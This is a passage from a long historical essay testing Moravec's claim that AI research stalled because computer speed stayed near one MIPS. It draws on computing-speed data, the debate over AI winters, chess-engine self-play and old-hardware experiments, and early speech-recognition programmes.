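IBM's own researchers, including its speech group, could use the company's mainframes. On McCallum's list, IBM's large models of the 1970s ran at up to about six times the speed of a VAX (3.5 times for the 370/165 of 1971, 5.7 for the 370/195 of 1973 and 2.4 for the 3033 of 1978). The 3081 of 1981 ran at 7.5 times the speed of a VAX, and the largest 3090 of 1985, priced at $9.3 million, ran at 38 times. An AI researcher with sole use of a mainframe in 1985 would have had far more than one MIPS, but many people usually shared such machines.

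Supercomputers were faster still. McCallum rates the Cray-1 of 1976 at 86 times the speed of a VAX, and Moravec rates it at 150 MIPS. But Moravec told Hanson that almost all of the few supercomputers were in national laboratories designing nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency breaking codes, and that even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. The Control Data and Cray computers that ran chess programs did so while their makers were testing them, before shipping them to the weapons laboratories.

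His appendix strengthens Hanson's suggestion that AI researchers should have pooled their money. In 1976 the Cray-1 cost $10 million, as much as 20 KL-10s. The Cray ran at 150 MIPS and the 20 KL-10s at a combined 46, so pooling would have bought about three times as much computing, in a single, far faster machine. By 1986 the advantage had reversed, and a Sun-3 gave two and a half times as much speed per dollar as a Cray-2. Small machines were therefore a sensible purchase for AI laboratories in the late 1980s, though they had not been ten years earlier. The 1976 comparison overstates the Cray's advantage for AI, however, because much of its speed came from hardware for doing arithmetic on long rows of numbers, which few AI programs of the 1970s could have used.

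The Connection Machine was the most direct attempt to build a supercomputer for AI. Danny Hillis conceived it at MIT in the early 1980s, partly to search large networks of facts in parallel, and his company Thinking Machines sold it. Moravec recalled that a few AI sites, including the research institute SRI, received CM-2 models with 4,096 processors. Each processor was tiny and exchanged data with its neighbours in a grid, which suited simulations of fluids or materials.

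The multiprocessor machine did not suit Moravec's robot program. The program kept a map of the robot's surroundings on one grid, took in sensor readings on another, and had to realign the two repeatedly. Each realignment required slow data transfers between processors, so he got only about 40 MIPS from the machine, twice the speed of the Sparc-2 workstation on his desk. Two Sparc-2s would have been cheaper and much easier to program. He reported that other users had the same experience.

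This account comes from Moravec alone, and his theory is stronger if the exceptions are unimportant. Some groups did better with programs that fitted the grid. But Moravec had good reason to want the machine to work, and he had proposed something like it in 1976. Its successor, the CM-5, linked ordinary Sparc processors through a more flexible network and would have been more useful, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford.

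Laboratories could also combine the workstations they already had. Thirty Sparc-2s would have supplied 600 MIPS to a program that split into independent pieces, as many learning programs do. Moravec ran such programs over the holidays, but he could not control a robot that way on a working day because colleagues complained that their machines had slowed down. From the late 1980s, a patient researcher with a suitable problem could use far more computing power than one machine provided.

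### How training runs grew on slow machines

Records of training compute seem to contradict the freeze altogether. The milestone systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected imply that training compute grew roughly a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990. Their 95 percent range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, so the growth could be anything from 5,000-fold to more than two million-fold. Even the lowest figure is hundreds of times larger than the 17-fold rise in machine speed.

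An earlier count gave a similar result. In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added ten older results to the company's study *AI and Compute*. According to Sevilla and colleagues, they found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 until 2012, which is a 33,000-fold increase over 30 years. The agreement is not very strong confirmation, because both groups looked for famous results and probably included some of the same systems.

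Flat speed and growing training compute are compatible because

training compute = speed of the machine × share of its time × length of the run.

On the trend line, a milestone system used about 7 × 10⁵ operations in 1960 and about 8 × 10¹⁰ in 1990. If each operation took one instruction, the 1960 system would have run for five or six seconds on a PDP-1, and the 1990 system for about 11 hours on a Sun-3. The Sun-3 was 17 times as fast as the PDP-1, so the remaining factor of about 7,400 would have come from longer runs.

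Researchers could not lengthen their runs by another factor of 7,400, because an 11-hour run would then take more than nine years. Even 11 hours is optimistic, because at the VAX's measured floating-point speed the 1990 run would take about a week. On the same trend, a run at that speed would take a month by about 1994. After that, training compute could keep growing at the old rate only if researchers got faster machines or used more of them, and in the 1990s they did. If the trend line is roughly right, the speed of ordinary machines became a hard limit on milestone learning systems only around the time the freeze ended.

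That weakens Moravec's case for learning programs, but less than it first appears. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run of each system, since papers seldom report failed attempts or the trials used to design the network. A researcher whose runs take a second can try thousands of versions in a week, while one whose runs take a week can try about 50 in a year. So as final runs grew longer, each researcher could do fewer experiments. Moravec's argument that progress depends on trial and error is about the number of experiments, which nobody seems to have recorded.

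The sample is also biased toward growth. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems that had many citations, historical importance or a significant advance in performance, and they dropped those that used far less computing than others of their time. A laboratory that made no progress because its computer was too small would not appear in the sample.

### The premise on each of its three readings

The premise that AI research computers stayed near one MIPS is about half right if it refers to the typical researcher's machine. From the PDP-1 to the Sun-3, speed rose by 11 percent a year, well behind the 30 percent annual rise in speed per dollar. Speed was flat only from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, a little over a decade rather than three. The KL-10, VAX and Sun-3 used in that period differed in speed by no more than the error in their ratings.

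Hanson proposed reading the premise as a claim about the fastest machine available to any AI researcher. Read that way, it is false, because chess programmers used supercomputers and IBM's staff had mainframes several times faster than a VAX. Moravec never denied that there were exceptions. If his claim is right, the groups with faster machines should have done better than the rest. Outside chess, though, most of the exceptional machines of the 1970s were only a few times faster than a KL-10, so they would have made a large difference only if ability is very sensitive to speed.

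The premise is clearly wrong for the total computation used for learning systems, but it may hold for symbolic programs, for which nobody has compiled comparable records.

Moravec's argument depends more on when computers stopped getting faster than on whether they ran at exactly one MIPS. He needed AI to have stagnated while computer speeds stayed the same, but the machines on sale to AI laboratories became about 14 times faster between 1964 and 1975, and no faster between 1975 and 1986. If AI made as little progress in the first period as in the second, unchanged speeds cannot explain the lack of progress in both. Moravec could still argue that 2 MIPS was as hopeless as 0.2 for a task that needs 1,000, but then the shortage of computing power would explain the stagnation whether or not speeds had risen.

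## Did AI research stagnate between the 1960s and the 1990s?

Moravec claimed that AI stagnated for thirty years, but the computers its laboratories could buy stayed at about the same speed only between about 1975 and the late 1980s. If computer speed determined how fast AI advanced, its progress should have been uneven too, so it matters when the field stalled as well as whether it did.

The answer also depends on what "progress" means. People in this debate use the word for new methods, better performance at a particular task, or machines coming closer to human ability in general. A program can beat a checkers champion without being able to do anything else, and a new way of training neural networks may take decades to become useful.

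### The case for stagnation

Moravec (1978) wrote in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that computers were "still much stupider than people in most areas", although researchers had put thousands of person-years into the problem in the previous decade alone. By his later account, early robot programs took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, often failed, and did not improve substantially for decades. His thesis robot, the Stanford Cart, took five hours to cover 30 metres around 1980.

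Two official reviews had already reached harsh verdicts, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel of scientists working for the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, reviewed machine translation and found that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than people. American funding for the work then dried up. People had to type in the Russian text and correct the English output, and this labour made up much of the expense, so a faster computer would have removed only part of the cost.

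The other review was James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed work meant to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. So he accepted that programs could get better at particular tasks, but denied that this brought them closer to general intelligence.

Lighthill blamed AI's disappointing results mainly on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast that methods that work on small problems fail on larger ones. The toy worlds of blocks used by many AI programs in those years show the problem. Five labelled blocks can be arranged in stacks in 501 ways, ten blocks in about 59 million, and twelve in about 12 billion. A machine a thousand times faster could list every arrangement for only two more blocks in the same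 time. If Lighthill was right, slow computers were not the main reason for the disappointing results, and Moravec's faster machines would not have solved the problem.

Lighthill was not a neutral judge. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. But AI researchers ran into the same difficulty. In the 1970s they applied the new theory of computational complexity to planning, learning and reasoning, and kept finding problems that every known method takes exponential time to solve in the worst case.

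The freeze in computer speed that Moravec describes explains little of what ALPAC and Lighthill criticised, because both reported while the machines on sale to AI laboratories were still getting faster.

Overoptimistic forecasts by AI researchers also made the field's results look worse. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Compared with that forecast, almost any realistic rate of progress would look like stagnation.

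### A field that kept growing

Haigh argues that the first "AI winter", a collapse of faith and funding that popular histories date from 1974 to 1980, never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, which rose from about 600 in 1969 to 1,241 in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded a national association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, which most histories call a golden age.

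These figures measure interest rather than results, and Haigh offers them only as a first step. Some of the growth came from the expansion of computer science as a whole. According to his later article *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in one year at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 a decade later. This sixfold rise is similar to SIGART's between 1969 and 1978. AI seems to have grown about as fast as the rest of the subject, which is still hard to reconcile with a collapse.

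Haigh attributes the gloomier memory of the period to funding cuts at a few famous laboratories. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. People from those places gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Moravec fits this description, having spent the 1970s at Stanford working on an ageing PDP-10.

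The number of researchers grew, which fits Moravec's explanation that the freeze happened because more groups shared the money for computers. But the growth also means that many more people were trying things in the 1970s, and robots still took hours to cross a room.

### New methods in the slow years

Methods did not stall. One of the most useful was A\*, a form of heuristic search (search that uses an estimate to decide what to try first). Peter Hart and two colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute published it in 1968. To find a route, A\* gives each partial route n the score

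f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance covered so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight line to the destination. It always extends the route with the lowest score. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest.

Logic programming emerged in the early 1970s with the language Prolog. The programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. In the same decade, IBM researchers applied hidden Markov models to speech recognition. These models treat the spoken words as a hidden sequence and use probabilities estimated from examples to find the words most likely to have produced the recorded sounds. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train neural networks with layers between input and output,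 though most of the method's successes came later.

Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which he set out in a 1988 book, show how much an idea can save. A program that reasons about 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts, such as symptoms and diseases, would in general need a probability for each of 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion numbers. Pearl drew a network linking each fact to its direct causes, so that

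P(x₁, …, x₃₀) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(x₃₀ | causes of x₃₀).

If each of the 30 facts has at most three direct causes, the program needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers, over four million times fewer. Answering questions can still take exponential time when the network has many interlocking connections, but no hardware of the period could have matched that reduction.

Even robotics gained new methods. In the 1980s Moravec's laboratory found a way to map a room from unreliable sensors by dividing it into a grid and adding up the evidence that each cell was empty or occupied. In 1992 the group made a three-dimensional version that took about a hundredth as much computation, a saving equal to nearly seven years of hardware progress at the 1990s rate.

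Much of this work happened outside what people then called AI, as Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (2024). IBM did not regard its speech research as AI, and Rumelhart worked in a psychology department. In her 1983 AI textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. A reader could therefore argue that mainstream AI stagnated while neighbouring fields advanced. Moravec can't easily make this argument, because he counts speech and text recognition among AI's successes of the 1990s, so he should also count the years of work that led to them.

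### Which tasks stalled

The stagnation claim is stronger for performance. Moravec's 1978 article and his 1998 article describe what programs could do at different dates, and other accounts fill in the rest:

| Task | 1960s and early 1970s | Around 1980 | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Arthur Samuel's program beats a Connecticut champion | Samuel's program, 20 years old, occasionally beats champions | Chinook, a Canadian program, consistently beats the world champion |
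| Symbolic mathematics | Slagle's program passes a first-year calculus exam | MIT's MACSYMA solves problems that its users would otherwise have left alone | Commercial programs run on personal computers |
| Robot navigation | The Cart follows a white line | The Cart crosses an obstacle course in five hours | Robots map corridors as they move |
| Speech | A few isolated words | Commands from a hundred-word vocabulary | Continuous speech with several thousand words |
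| Language | SHRDLU discusses toy blocks | Simplified typed English on narrow subjects | Rough translation |

Progress in checkers stalled, with one program staying near the top for two decades. Symbolic mathematics advanced on slow machines, through a ten-year effort at MIT to collect specialised knowledge of algebra and calculus. Robots and speech programs improved before 1990 but remained far from useful to most people. Moravec thought computers were most underpowered for such perceptual tasks, so the pattern fits his argument fairly well.

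The language row makes the early programs look better than they were. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about blocks on a simulated table and seemed to understand them. According to Haigh, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even in its tiny world. Judging the field by its 1971 demonstrations would have suggested rapid progress and then a long stall when nobody could extend them, but some of that apparent stagnation was a correction of earlier claims.

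Some programs on one-MIPS machines were commercially useful. XCON, which turned customers' orders for VAX computers into working configurations, started with 480 rules. Digital, the manufacturer, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other firms could afford that.

Progress toward general human ability is the hardest kind to measure. It stalled most completely and did not resume in the 1990s. Haigh quotes Brooks's complaint that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." This lack of progress can't settle the dispute about computing power, because neither Moravec nor McCarthy would have expected a great change. A 500-MIPS machine of 1998 was still 200,000 times slower than Moravec's estimate for the brain, and McCarthy thought the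 ideas were missing.

### Was it the money?

According to Moravec, money determined which machines AI researchers had. But the same budgets paid for researchers, students and programmers, so if a laboratory loses half its money and its results decline, the cause may be slow computers, a shortage of people, or both.

Disappointing results may have contributed to the lack of computing power as much as they resulted from it. Machine translation lost its funding because its results were poor. Moravec himself wrote that AI looked unpromising by 1970 and that laboratories then made do with ageing equipment.

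One funding cut had little to do with AI's results. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding research that was not directly related to military needs. Because the decision came from outside AI, it is closer to a fair test of the computing-power argument, but it reduced the money for people and machines together. Moravec noted in 1978 that the PDP-10s still in use were a decade old and that new machines at a similar price were ten times faster. Nobody can say how much the famous laboratories lost from keeping old computers and how much from losing staff.

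Moravec argued in *Robots, After All* (2003) that mobile robots might have developed sooner on supercomputers, "but pointlessly", because a robot driver would replace work worth perhaps $10 an hour while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. This is a stronger argument against selling such a robot than against building one for research. If price-performance doubled every two years, the fiftyfold gap would close in about 11 years, and a laboratory that had paid for supercomputer time would have had its methods ready by then.

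The 1980s and 1990s are more informative than the 1970s because funding and computer speed moved in opposite directions in those decades. In the early 1980s, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project led the US government to spend heavily on AI, and companies invested heavily in expert systems, but the typical researcher's machine stayed at about one or two MIPS. If a shortage of money had caused the stall, robots should have improved markedly in those years, but the Pentagon's research agency gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987.

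In the 1990s, by contrast, grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. The fall in attendance overstates the decline in research, since conferences during the boom had drawn crowds from industry. But Ted Senator also writes in *Implications for AI Research* that AI busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment. Meanwhile, the computers used for AI became much faster, and most of the successes that Moravec cited date from that decade. Generous funding is therefore an unlikely explanation for these successes.

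Money spent in the 1980s may still have contributed to later progress. Haigh notes that the abandoned vehicle programme had funded Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, whose road-following vehicles were one of Moravec's main examples of what 100 MIPS made possible. Much of the boom's money had also gone to expert systems, which would not have benefited from faster progress in robot vision. After 1990, research methods changed as well as computers. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the dominant symbolic approach made room for new ideas, including the statistical methods that took over language processing by about 1992. The successes of the 1990s are therefore evidence against money as the main cause of the earlier stall, but they came from both faster machines and newly popular methods.

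## Chess, where hardware and software can be tested separately

Chess can help separate the effects of faster machines and better methods, which arrived together in the 1990s. The rules stay the same and many old programs still run, so anyone can play an old program against a new one on machines of any speed and count the points.

Moravec used chess as his comparison because it had escaped the freeze in computing power. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored it for the publicity. On his chart, the best programs climb from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

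These are Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player who is D points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent.

McCarthy expected computer chess to progress faster than it did. According to *Chess and Informatics*, a talk on the history of the subject, the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Newell $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy won the deciding match 4½ to 1½, but the program, Chess 4.7, won one game, the first any computer had won against a master. In 1981 Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, became the first program to earn a master's rating. Belle, which ran on purpose-built hardware, was the next. This order fits Moravec's argument that progress depended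 on computing power, but the programs improved as well.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). At the end of each sequence, the program scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that might count one point for a pawn, three for a bishop, and smaller amounts for factors such as king safety. It then works backward, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

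With about 30 legal moves in a position, a search of d plies covers 30ᵈ lines. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips most of them without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level. It turns to move B and finds a reply that wins one of its bishops and gives up nothing in return. It can drop B at once, because the opponent's other replies cannot make B any better. If the program tries the best moves first, the work grows only as the square root of 30ᵈ, so each extra ply multiplies it by between five and six. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn that the factor is six in practice. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in speed adds almost four plies, instead of the two it adds to an exhaustive search. A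 factor of six also fits Deep Blue. At 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, it examined 36 billion positions, which lies between 6¹³ and 6¹⁴, and Moravec reported that it looked 14 plies ahead on average.

Programmers can also improve play without a faster machine. They can write a better evaluation function, or find better rules for which lines to cut short and which to follow further.

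### What Deep Blue's victory measured

Moravec used Deep Blue to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess programs on ordinary computers took about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue did the work of a machine running at

200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 million MIPS.

He rounded this to 3 million. Most of that speed came from chips that could only play chess, and as a general-purpose computer Deep Blue had only about 1,000 MIPS. Three million MIPS is about a thirtieth of the 100 million that he thought would match a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, and concluded that the near-equal match supported his estimate. But he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency, so almost any result could have fit the estimate.

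Moravec credited the rise of computer chess to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring, and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences searched. That increase implies that the earliest programs examined about 20 positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, they would have needed a third of a MIPS, the speed he gave for the IBM 7090 of 1959, so his figures are consistent. By comparison, Brooks's figure of a few thousand moves a second for MacHack in the mid-1960s looks much too high.

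Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of Deep Blue's original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran perhaps a thousand times faster. But the matches with Kasparov don't show how much speed alone contributed, because IBM also changed how the machine evaluated positions. In 1996, Deep Blue searched 100 million positions a second with 256 chess chips and lost 4 to 2. For the 1997 rematch, IBM installed 480 new chips, which doubled the speed and evaluated more than 8,000 features of a position instead of 6,400. The team could now also adjust the evaluation between games, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article from that year. Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½.

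### The same program at different speeds

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories in 1977. He then measured the effect of searching deeper by playing Belle against itself, with one copy looking a ply further than the other. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the score came from the extra search. Other programmers repeated the experiment, and Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected their results and added his own on Fritz 6, a leading commercial program:

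| Program | Year | What differed between the copies | Games | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | Depth, from 3 to 8 plies | 100 | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | Depth, from 4 to 9 plies | 300 | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | Thinking time | 6,882 | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech | 1990 | Depth, from 4 to 9 plies | 1,056, including Lotech's | 195 per ply |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Speed | 450 | 109 per doubling |
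| The Turk | 1997 | Depth, from 3 to 9 plies | 480 | About 200 per ply |
| Fritz 6 | 2000 | Depth, from 5 to 12 plies | 14,650 | 159 for the first extra ply, 84 for the last |

If each extra ply takes six times as much computation, Belle gained 84 to 95 rating points each time its speed doubled. This rate hardly declined as the search got deeper, which was striking at the time because most people had expected extra search to matter less and less. The second Belle experiment and those with TechMate and Hitech showed only weak signs of such a decline.

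Heinz showed that the early matches were too short to settle the question. Belle's copies played only 20 games at each pair of depths. By his formula, a score of 75 percent over 20 games has a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 40 to nearly 500 rating points. He thought each match needed 1,000 games and played at least that many with Fritz. The deeper copy's advantage peaked at 169 points, for seven plies against six, and then fell with each additional ply. As the search depth increased, the deeper copy won less and drew more, but lost about as often. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found that they supported declining returns more strongly than Heinz had claimed.

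A later experiment with another engine, Houdini 3, covered a wider range of speeds and also found that extra speed helps less as a program gets faster. Doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 rating points, while doubling it from two million to four million added 79.

What a program knows about chess also affects how much it gains from speed. Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge, gained 232 rating points per extra ply of search, compared with 195 for Hitech. Those matches had only 16 games each, so the difference could be chance. But Guid and Bratko, who tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, also found that the decline in returns from deeper search depended on the quality of the evaluation function.

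### How much of the rise came from speed

A ten-million-fold increase in search is about 23 doublings, and the best programs gained about 1,900 rating points between 1956 and 1997. That is about 82 points per doubling, slightly less than Belle gained per doubling. Taken at face value, Thompson's results mean that speed explains the whole rise and that forty years of better programming contributed nothing. Levy and Newborn came close to this conclusion for the years 1978 to 1989, and Grace found it implausible because it left so little room for better programming.

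One likely explanation is that matches between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest. Version 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3 in its developers' own tests, but only 379 points stronger on a rating list that includes many other programs. If Belle's figures were too high by the same ratio, a doubling was worth 50 to 57 points, and speed accounts for about two-thirds of the rise to 1997. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from a different program 40 years later.

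Grace put hardware's share lower. She found that programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware was probably responsible for about half of that, though she called the estimates "very noisy". Part of her evidence came from 2008, when the Swedish association that rates chess programs moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many processor cores and a newer type of operating system. The average program gained 120 points. After she subtracted what the extra cores and the new system should have contributed, at most 30 points were left for the doubled speed, compared with the 60 that chess programmers usually assumed as a rule of thumb.

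Her direct evidence that software had improved was a comparison on equal hardware. Rybka was the strongest program in 2006. By 2013, a later version was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version on the same machine, and the best rival program was 256 points stronger.

### A modern program on an old computer

In 2020 a LessWrong user, hippke, ran the reverse experiment and described it in *Measuring hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for some task but nobody has good enough programs. hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could examine, to imitate slower and slower machines. hippke then calculated its rating at each speed from thousands of games against weaker copies of itself and older programs.

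When limited to about 68 MIPS, Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, a rating of 2,850. A 486 personal computer from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS, so with better software, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue used the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times Stockfish's 68.

Several things make the old computer look better in this test than it should. According to a comment on the forum version of *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory, almost unheard of on a 486. Programs and people also earn their ratings against different opponents, so equal ratings do not guarantee equal strength. hippke thought the speed estimates could be wrong by up to 50 percent, but even a tenfold error would leave a several-thousandfold gap between the modern program and Deep Blue. hippke found a smaller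 advantage, of 100 to 1,000 times, over ordinary programs on the personal computers of the day.

The test also undermines Moravec's use of Deep Blue. If 68 MIPS is enough to play like Kasparov, then by Moravec's reasoning Kasparov used his brain with an efficiency of about one in 1.5 million. The computing power Deep Blue needed depended as much on the chess programs of 1997 as on the difficulty of chess, so it is weak evidence about the brain.

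This is the best experimental support for McCarthy, but it does not cover the machines he was talking about. hippke found that the advantage of modern software shrinks on the 386 computers of the late 1980s, and remarked that on a very slow machine "you can't do very much, no matter what algorithm you have". A one-MIPS computer using 16,000 instructions per position would examine about 11,000 positions in three minutes, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,000 on the Houdini figures. According to Grace, the best programs of 1980 played at that level, and some of them had far faster hardware. So modern software might have let an ordinary laboratory computer during the freeze play as well as Belle, but probably not beat a grandmaster.

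In the 2021 post, hippke ran an old program, Rebel, on a new machine. Rebel was one of the strongest programs of the 1980s and 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish. Its rating on a 1990s computer was 2,415, over 1,100 points below Stockfish's, and because it lost every game, the test could not measure how much the faster machine helped it. Comparing Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021 worked better. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became eight times faster, which raised the older version's rating by 189 points.

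hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress, by dividing 189 by the gap between the versions (631 or 379 points). This seems to overstate the share of hardware. The gap compares the two versions on equal machines, so software accounts for all of it, and the 189 points come on top. On that basis the total gain was 568 to 820 points, and hardware supplied between a quarter and a third. The other measure points the same way, since better software was worth a 32-fold increase in computing and better processors an eightfold one. All the games were fast ones, at 30 seconds or less, and slower games might give a different answer.

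Larger claims have been made with little evidence. In a November 2025 forum thread, *The future of computer chess*, one participant wrote that a 2020 version of Stockfish easily beat the 2005 program Fruit with a thousandth of Fruit's thinking time. He gave no record of the games, and the version he cited was released after 2020.

### Who could have written Stockfish in 1994?

The experiments on old computers show that a 486 could have run a champion program, but not that anyone could have written that program with the computers of 1994. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had asked for the tests on old programs, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Modern engines contain knowledge that people produced with large computers, such as opening books, tables of solved endings and rules of thumb learned from huge numbers of games.

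The cost of tuning an evaluation function is easy to estimate. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a small change has made a program five points stronger. The better version should score 50.7 percent against the old one. By the formula that Heinz used, detecting so small a difference with 95 percent confidence takes

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.0072² ≈ 18,500 games,

or somewhat fewer if many are draws. At one minute a game, that is 13 days on a single computer. Testing a hundred such changes would take three and a half years, and many of them would turn out to be useless. A modern computer can play 16 or more games at once, at a far higher standard, and Stockfish's developers have compared each new version with the old ones in this way.

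Deep Blue's developers could not run so many trials and relied on grandmasters to help adjust the program's scoring. This fits Moravec's 1976 argument that faster machines let researchers test rival methods against each other. McCarthy could answer that a good enough theory of chess would have made so many trials unnecessary, but nobody has produced such a theory, and the programs that improved most did so by trial.

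This dependence has grown since 2020 in the strongest engines. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network trained on very large numbers of them. In the 2025 forum thread on the future of computer chess, a participant called mclane argued that the "enormous hardware power" of graphics processors had made it possible to replace hand-tuned evaluation functions with networks. Networks are also harder to move to old machines. In hippke's 2020 test, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000.

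### How far chess stands for the rest of AI

Chess suits a fast machine unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can generate every legal move and compute the resulting position exactly. A crude evaluation function is enough to start with, since deeper search corrects many of its mistakes. Programmers can also use game results to judge whether a change helped.

The benefit of deeper search varies even among board games. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported that a chess program scored about 80 percent against a copy that looked one ply less far ahead, and that this advantage held as both searched deeper. In checkers and Othello, the advantage shrank with depth. They believed that chess had diminishing returns too, but that the programs' frequent errors and the length of games between copies hid them. Heinz doubted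 their statistics, but his own results with Fritz showed the decline they expected.

Go is a harder case for both sides. Grace found that a sixfold increase in speed added about 260 points to the rating of a mid-range Go program, about as much as a chess program gained. Go programs had improved by roughly one stone a year for three decades (a stone is the unit of head start given to a weaker player), and hardware again seemed to account for about half of that. Yet they were still well short of the best human players when she wrote, 16 years after Deep Blue. The gain per doubling of speed does not show how much a program still has to improve to match them.

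Others have since drawn wider conclusions from these games. Richard Sutton made chess a leading example of his bitter lesson, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson et al., 2022) examined chess and Go alongside weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. All five have a numerical measure of success. Most of Moravec's opponents worked on reasoning and language problems, which had no agreed score, and a conversation has no list of legal moves. Nobody could therefore measure in the same way how much an old program for those problems would gain from a faster machine.

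## Speech recognition and government programmes that bought faster machines

Speech recognition is the closest thing outside games to the chess experiments, because a transcript is easy to score by counting the words a program got wrong. It was also one of Moravec's main examples of an old idea that began to work once computers got faster. In 1971, a group of researchers estimated how much computing power it would need.

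### The 1971 target and Harpy

Allen Newell chaired the group, which worked for ARPA. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, its members first considered a system that would recognise 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. They decided three years was too short and proposed a five-year programme with an easier goal. A program should follow continuous speech from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of the sentences. A sentence counted as misunderstood only if the program would have done the wrong thing, so mishearing "the" usually didn't count.

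The group also allowed the program to take a few times as long as the speech itself on a 100-MIPS computer. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, converts this to about 300 million instructions per second of speech (300 MIPSS). Carnegie Mellon measured its results on a PDP-10 that ran at about a third of a MIPS, so the target assumed a computer nearly 300 times faster. ARPA's budget for the project was $15 million, according to EBSCO.

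Four systems reached the final tests in September 1976. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give their results. All four had vocabularies of 1,000 to 1,100 words, but their grammars differed a good deal in how many words they allowed at each point:

| System | Builder | Words the grammar allowed next, on average | Sentences misunderstood | Computing used (MIPSS) |
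|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 33 | 5% | 28 |
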